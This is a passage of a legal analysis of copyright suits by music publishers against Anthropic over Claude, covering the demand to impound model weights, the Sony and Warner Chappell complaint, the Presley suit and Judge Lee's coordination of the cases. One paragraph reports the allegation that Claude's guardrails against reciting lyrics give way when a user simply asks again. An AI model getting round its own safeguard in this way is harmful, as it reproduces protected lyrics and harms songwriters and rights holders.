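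This is a weak legal argument. Heck was talking about covert copying by a competitor, and her opinion of it doesn't help a judge weigh the four fair use factors for song lyrics. The argument may work better on a jury, and Busch has won a jury trial before, representing Marvin Gaye's family in the "Blurred Lines" case.

Josh Gruss, Round Hill's chief executive, said the company intends to take both cases to trial and won't accept an outcome that deprives songwriters and artists of "their rightful share of compensation". That rules out a small settlement, though Round Hill might still accept a large one. Most plaintiffs with a strong case say they are ready for trial, partly because saying so improves the settlement offers they get.

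Music Business Worldwide asked Anthropic for comment but did not report a reply.

### Could a court seize Claude's weights?

Round Hill wants Anthropic to hand over every unauthorised copy of its songs, including copies held in "model weights", to be impounded (taken into the court's custody) or destroyed. BMG, Sony and Warner Chappell also want infringing copies destroyed, but Round Hill's wording directly targets the trained models.

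The request relies on section 503 of the Copyright Act, which covers infringing copies as well as printing plates, master tapes and other articles that could be used to reproduce them.

Round Hill therefore has two ways to argue that the section applies. One is that the weights are a copy. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which it can be reproduced, with or without a machine. If Claude can recite "Iris" from its weights alone, the disk that holds them arguably fits that definition. Anthropic can reply that a model does not store particular texts, as OpenAI argued unsuccessfully in Munich. Round Hill's argument is much weaker for songs that Claude can't recite.

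The other way is to treat the weights like a printing plate. Round Hill would then have to show only that Anthropic can use the weights to produce infringing copies, not that a lyric is stored in them. This argument might survive a ruling that training is fair use, because it depends on Claude's outputs.

But a plate for a pirated songbook has no other use, while Claude's weights also produce computer code, translations and everything else the model writes. A judge would therefore probably prefer to order Anthropic to block the songs in Claude's answers.

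Seizing a model's weights would also be less effective than seizing a printing plate, because a company may keep copies of the file on many computers at once. An effective order would have to stop Anthropic from running the model at all. Judge Lee refused in March 2025 to ban training on lyrics while *Concord I* was pending, so she seems unlikely to take a whole model offline before a trial. Anthropic might have retired the models that Round Hill names by the time of a final judgment, and Round Hill would then have to prove its case again for their successors.

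American regulators have forced companies to delete models before. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete models it had built with users' pictures, but it did so through a settlement under consumer protection law. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy pirated files but not its models.

The demand may matter most in negotiations, because even a small chance of losing a leading model could raise the price of a settlement.

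### Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell

With this suit, the publishing arms of all three major music companies were suing Anthropic. The plaintiffs are 11 companies in the Warner group and 24 in the Sony group, including Jobete, which published many of Motown's hits. According to Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property*, they filed the complaint late on Friday night, 28 August, which probably explains why some outlets date it to the 29th.

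The defendants are Anthropic and two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Ben Mann. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sony Music Publishing sues Anthropic* (2026) notes that the complaint looks much like the one in *Concord II*, and the law firm Oppenheim + Zebrak represents the plaintiffs in both. The four counts are:

| Count | Defendants |
|---|---|
| Direct infringement by torrenting | Anthropic, Amodei and Mann |
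| Contributory infringement by torrenting | Amodei and Mann |
| Direct infringement in training and outputs | Anthropic |
| Removal or alteration of CMI | Anthropic |

Press reports differ on the number of songs because the publishers attached two lists. Claims Journal's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over Songs Used in AI Training* (2026) refers to hundreds of pirated lyrics, while Axios reports "tens of thousands" of compositions. In their complaint, the publishers describe the first list as "hundreds or more" songs from torrented books, including "Livin' on a Prayer" and "Hallelujah". The second list has tens of thousands of songs that they say Anthropic used to train Claude.

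The publishers do not state the total damages they seek. If the longer list had 20,000 songs, about the fewest that "tens of thousands" could mean, the maximum for wilful infringement would be $3 billion, and one CMI removal per song could add as much as $500 million. At $750 a song, the infringement award would be $15 million. As in *Concord II*, the torrenting claims account for only a small part of the possible damages.

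The torrenting allegations largely repeat those in *Concord II*, but the two complaints differ on who used the word "sketchy". Sony and Warner Chappell quote Mann as calling LibGen "sketchy AF", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic* (2026). The *Concord II* publishers had attributed the word to Amodei. Both men may have used it, but each is responsible only for his own conduct, so the publishers will need to show what each man wrote.

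Amodei has a good chance of defeating the first count. He probably defeated the same claim in *Concord II* on 4 November, and Sony and Warner Chappell describe his role in essentially the same way.

The publishers also accuse Anthropic of scraping their lyrics from Musixmatch and LyricFind to avoid paying for them. If its own crawler scraped the lyrics, Anthropic can't blame whoever compiled a dataset. But Sony and Warner Chappell did not plead circumvention, which may mean they had no evidence that the crawler bypassed technical protections.

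Their allegation about "destructive scanning" concerns the second-hand books that Anthropic bought, cut up and scanned. They quote a 2024 planning document in which Anthropic wrote, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Anthropic may have wanted secrecy because it thought the scanning was wrong, or because it wanted to hide its plans from competitors. Alsup later ruled that the scanning was fair use. The quotation would be more damaging if the document gave copyright as the reason for the secrecy.

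The publishers say that users can get round Claude's guardrails against reciting lyrics simply by asking again. That would be easy to test. If it is true of current models, it would undermine the evidence in *Concord I* that the guardrails are "extremely effective". Lee's ruling of 4 November suggests that the publishers should save any such answers as exhibits.

Complete Music Update's *The Sony and Warner music publishers finally get round to suing Anthropic* (2026) points out that the publishers sued late enough to learn from earlier cases, and have shaped their complaint around those rulings. They lead with piracy, the part of *Bartz* that went badly for Anthropic. They also argue market dilution, which the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* failed to prove.

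Hong (2026) reports in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* that Anthropic rejected the allegations and said it would defend itself "robustly". The company called the case "the third lawsuit from the same lawyers" and accused them of recycling old allegations. It also said that training is "a transformative fair use", citing *Bartz*.

The objection that the suit recycles earlier claims is accurate but does little to help Anthropic. Sony and Warner Chappell own different songs from the earlier plaintiffs, so a win for Universal would not have paid them anything. If Anthropic copied all the publishers' lyrics in the same way, their complaints should be similar.

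### The Elvis Presley songs, and why so many suits came at once

Another music suit followed Reservoir's on Friday 23 October, according to PayAuthors' *Elvis Presley's rights holders sue Anthropic over 274 songs* (2026). The plaintiffs are a subsidiary of Authentic Brands Group, the licensing company that controls Elvis Presley's intellectual property, and other companies and trusts. They allege that Anthropic trained Claude on the songs' compositions and lyrics and that Claude still reproduces them.

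Kreps (2026), in *Elvis Presley Rightsholders Sue Anthropic for Training on 274 Songs Without Permission*, puts the claim at $41 million, based on the maximum of $150,000 per song. Bot Mutiny's *Elvis Presley Estate Licensor Sues Anthropic Over Songs* (2026), citing a *Guardian* report, says that the songs include "Can't Help Falling in Love" and "All Shook Up" and that Busch is again the lead lawyer. Presley wrote few of the songs he recorded, so the plaintiffs will have to trace their rights back to the people who did.

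Music publishers and rights holders brought four suits against Anthropic in under ten weeks. The three-year limit for suing may be one reason. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued on 18 October 2023, and the press covered their suit widely. Anthropic could argue that from that day, any music publisher should have known that Claude might have copied its lyrics. On that view, the deadline for suing over the earliest copying was Monday 19 October 2026, because the 18th was a Sunday.

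Round Hill, Sony and Warner Chappell sued by that date. Reservoir missed it by two days and the Presley plaintiffs by four, unless they had agreed with Anthropic to pause the time limit. Both can argue that they did not learn from news of someone else's lawsuit what had happened to their own songs.

The publishers had other reasons to sue in 2026. In July a court gave final approval to the *Bartz* settlement, which showed that Anthropic would pay a large sum over pirated works. In June *The Atlantic* published searchable music datasets, which Round Hill cites as newly available evidence.

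### How Judge Lee is coordinating the cases

All seven music suits against Anthropic are now before Judge Lee. She began coordinating them in the spring, when there were three. BMG had asked in April to have its case related to *Concord I*, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *BMG seeks to relate its case to Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026), and Lee agreed.

On 24 April, Judge Lee paused all three cases for about 90 days, with some exceptions. She gave two reasons in her *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026): the *Concord I* publishers had just tried to drop two of their claims, and the newer cases overlapped with the old one. The pause moved the fair use hearing from 15 July to 21 October (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Lee stays Concord Music v. Anthropic I 90 days*, 2026).

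Anthropic had wanted a longer pause only in *Concord II*. Lee refused to pause that case indefinitely because she thought a long delay would make it harder to resolve the cases as a group. She reasoned that because the torrenting claims were new, the two sides should exchange evidence on them whatever happened in *Concord I*.

Lee also asked whether the parties in *Concord II* could litigate a representative set of songs first and leave the rest for later. This approach suits some questions better than others. If Anthropic used the same extraction software on every lyrics page, the parties need to examine that software only once, but they have to examine ownership song by song because each song has its own contracts. Four months later, Round Hill offered 500 songs as a "bellwether", apparently to give Lee what she had asked for.

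BMG and Anthropic told Lee that some of BMG's songs overlap with those in the two Concord suits, and Anthropic suggested that the publishers might disagree about who owns which songs. One possible example is the Rolling Stones song "You Can't Always Get What You Want". BMG claims the song, and the *Concord II* publishers say Anthropic torrented a songbook of *Let It Bleed*, the album it appears on.

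Different publishers often own shares of the same song, so an overlap doesn't have to mean a dispute. BMG, Sony and Warner Chappell all name "Uptown Funk", which has a long list of credited writers. But the overlap matters for damages. When Congress passed the Copyright Act in 1976, the House committee explained that the number of statutory awards does not rise with the number of owners. If three publishers each own part of a song, Anthropic can argue that they must share one award, even though they sued separately. Adding up the maximum claims in all seven cases would therefore overstate what Anthropic could owe.

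Lee ordered the parties to report by 22 May on how likely ownership disputes were, and on whether she could decide fair use before resolving them. She went ahead with the fair use hearing in October, so she evidently did not think the disputes had to be resolved first. BMG and Concord planned to merge in the last quarter of 2026, which would remove any reason for them to dispute who owns a song.

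After the October hearing, Lee related the Reservoir and Presley cases to *Concord I*, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic*. She has not merged any of the seven cases, as far as these reports show, so each plaintiff keeps its own claims and its own lawyers. This is where they stood at the start of December:

| Case | Position |
|---|---|
| *Concord I* | Lee has heard the fair use motions but not ruled |
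| *Concord II* | Publishers are due to file an amended complaint |
| BMG | Hearing on Anthropic's motion to dismiss set for 24 February 2027 |
| Round Hill, Sony and Warner Chappell, Reservoir, Presley | Apparently waiting for *Concord II* |

Lee agreed to the parties' proposal to postpone amended complaints and motions to dismiss in the recently filed music cases until she decides Anthropic's expected motion against the new complaint in *Concord II*. The reports do not name the cases, but Reservoir's is almost certainly one of them. BMG's may be an exception, because Anthropic had already filed its motion to dismiss there.

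The stay replaces the ordinary deadlines in Reservoir's case, which would have required Anthropic to respond in November or December. Lee ruled on the last round of motions in *Concord II* three months after Anthropic filed them. If the next round takes as long, Anthropic may not have to answer Reservoir's complaint until spring 2027 or later.

The delay partly benefits Reservoir by letting it see which allegations about outputs and CMI satisfy Lee and revise its own complaint to match. Reservoir will get less help with its circumvention count.
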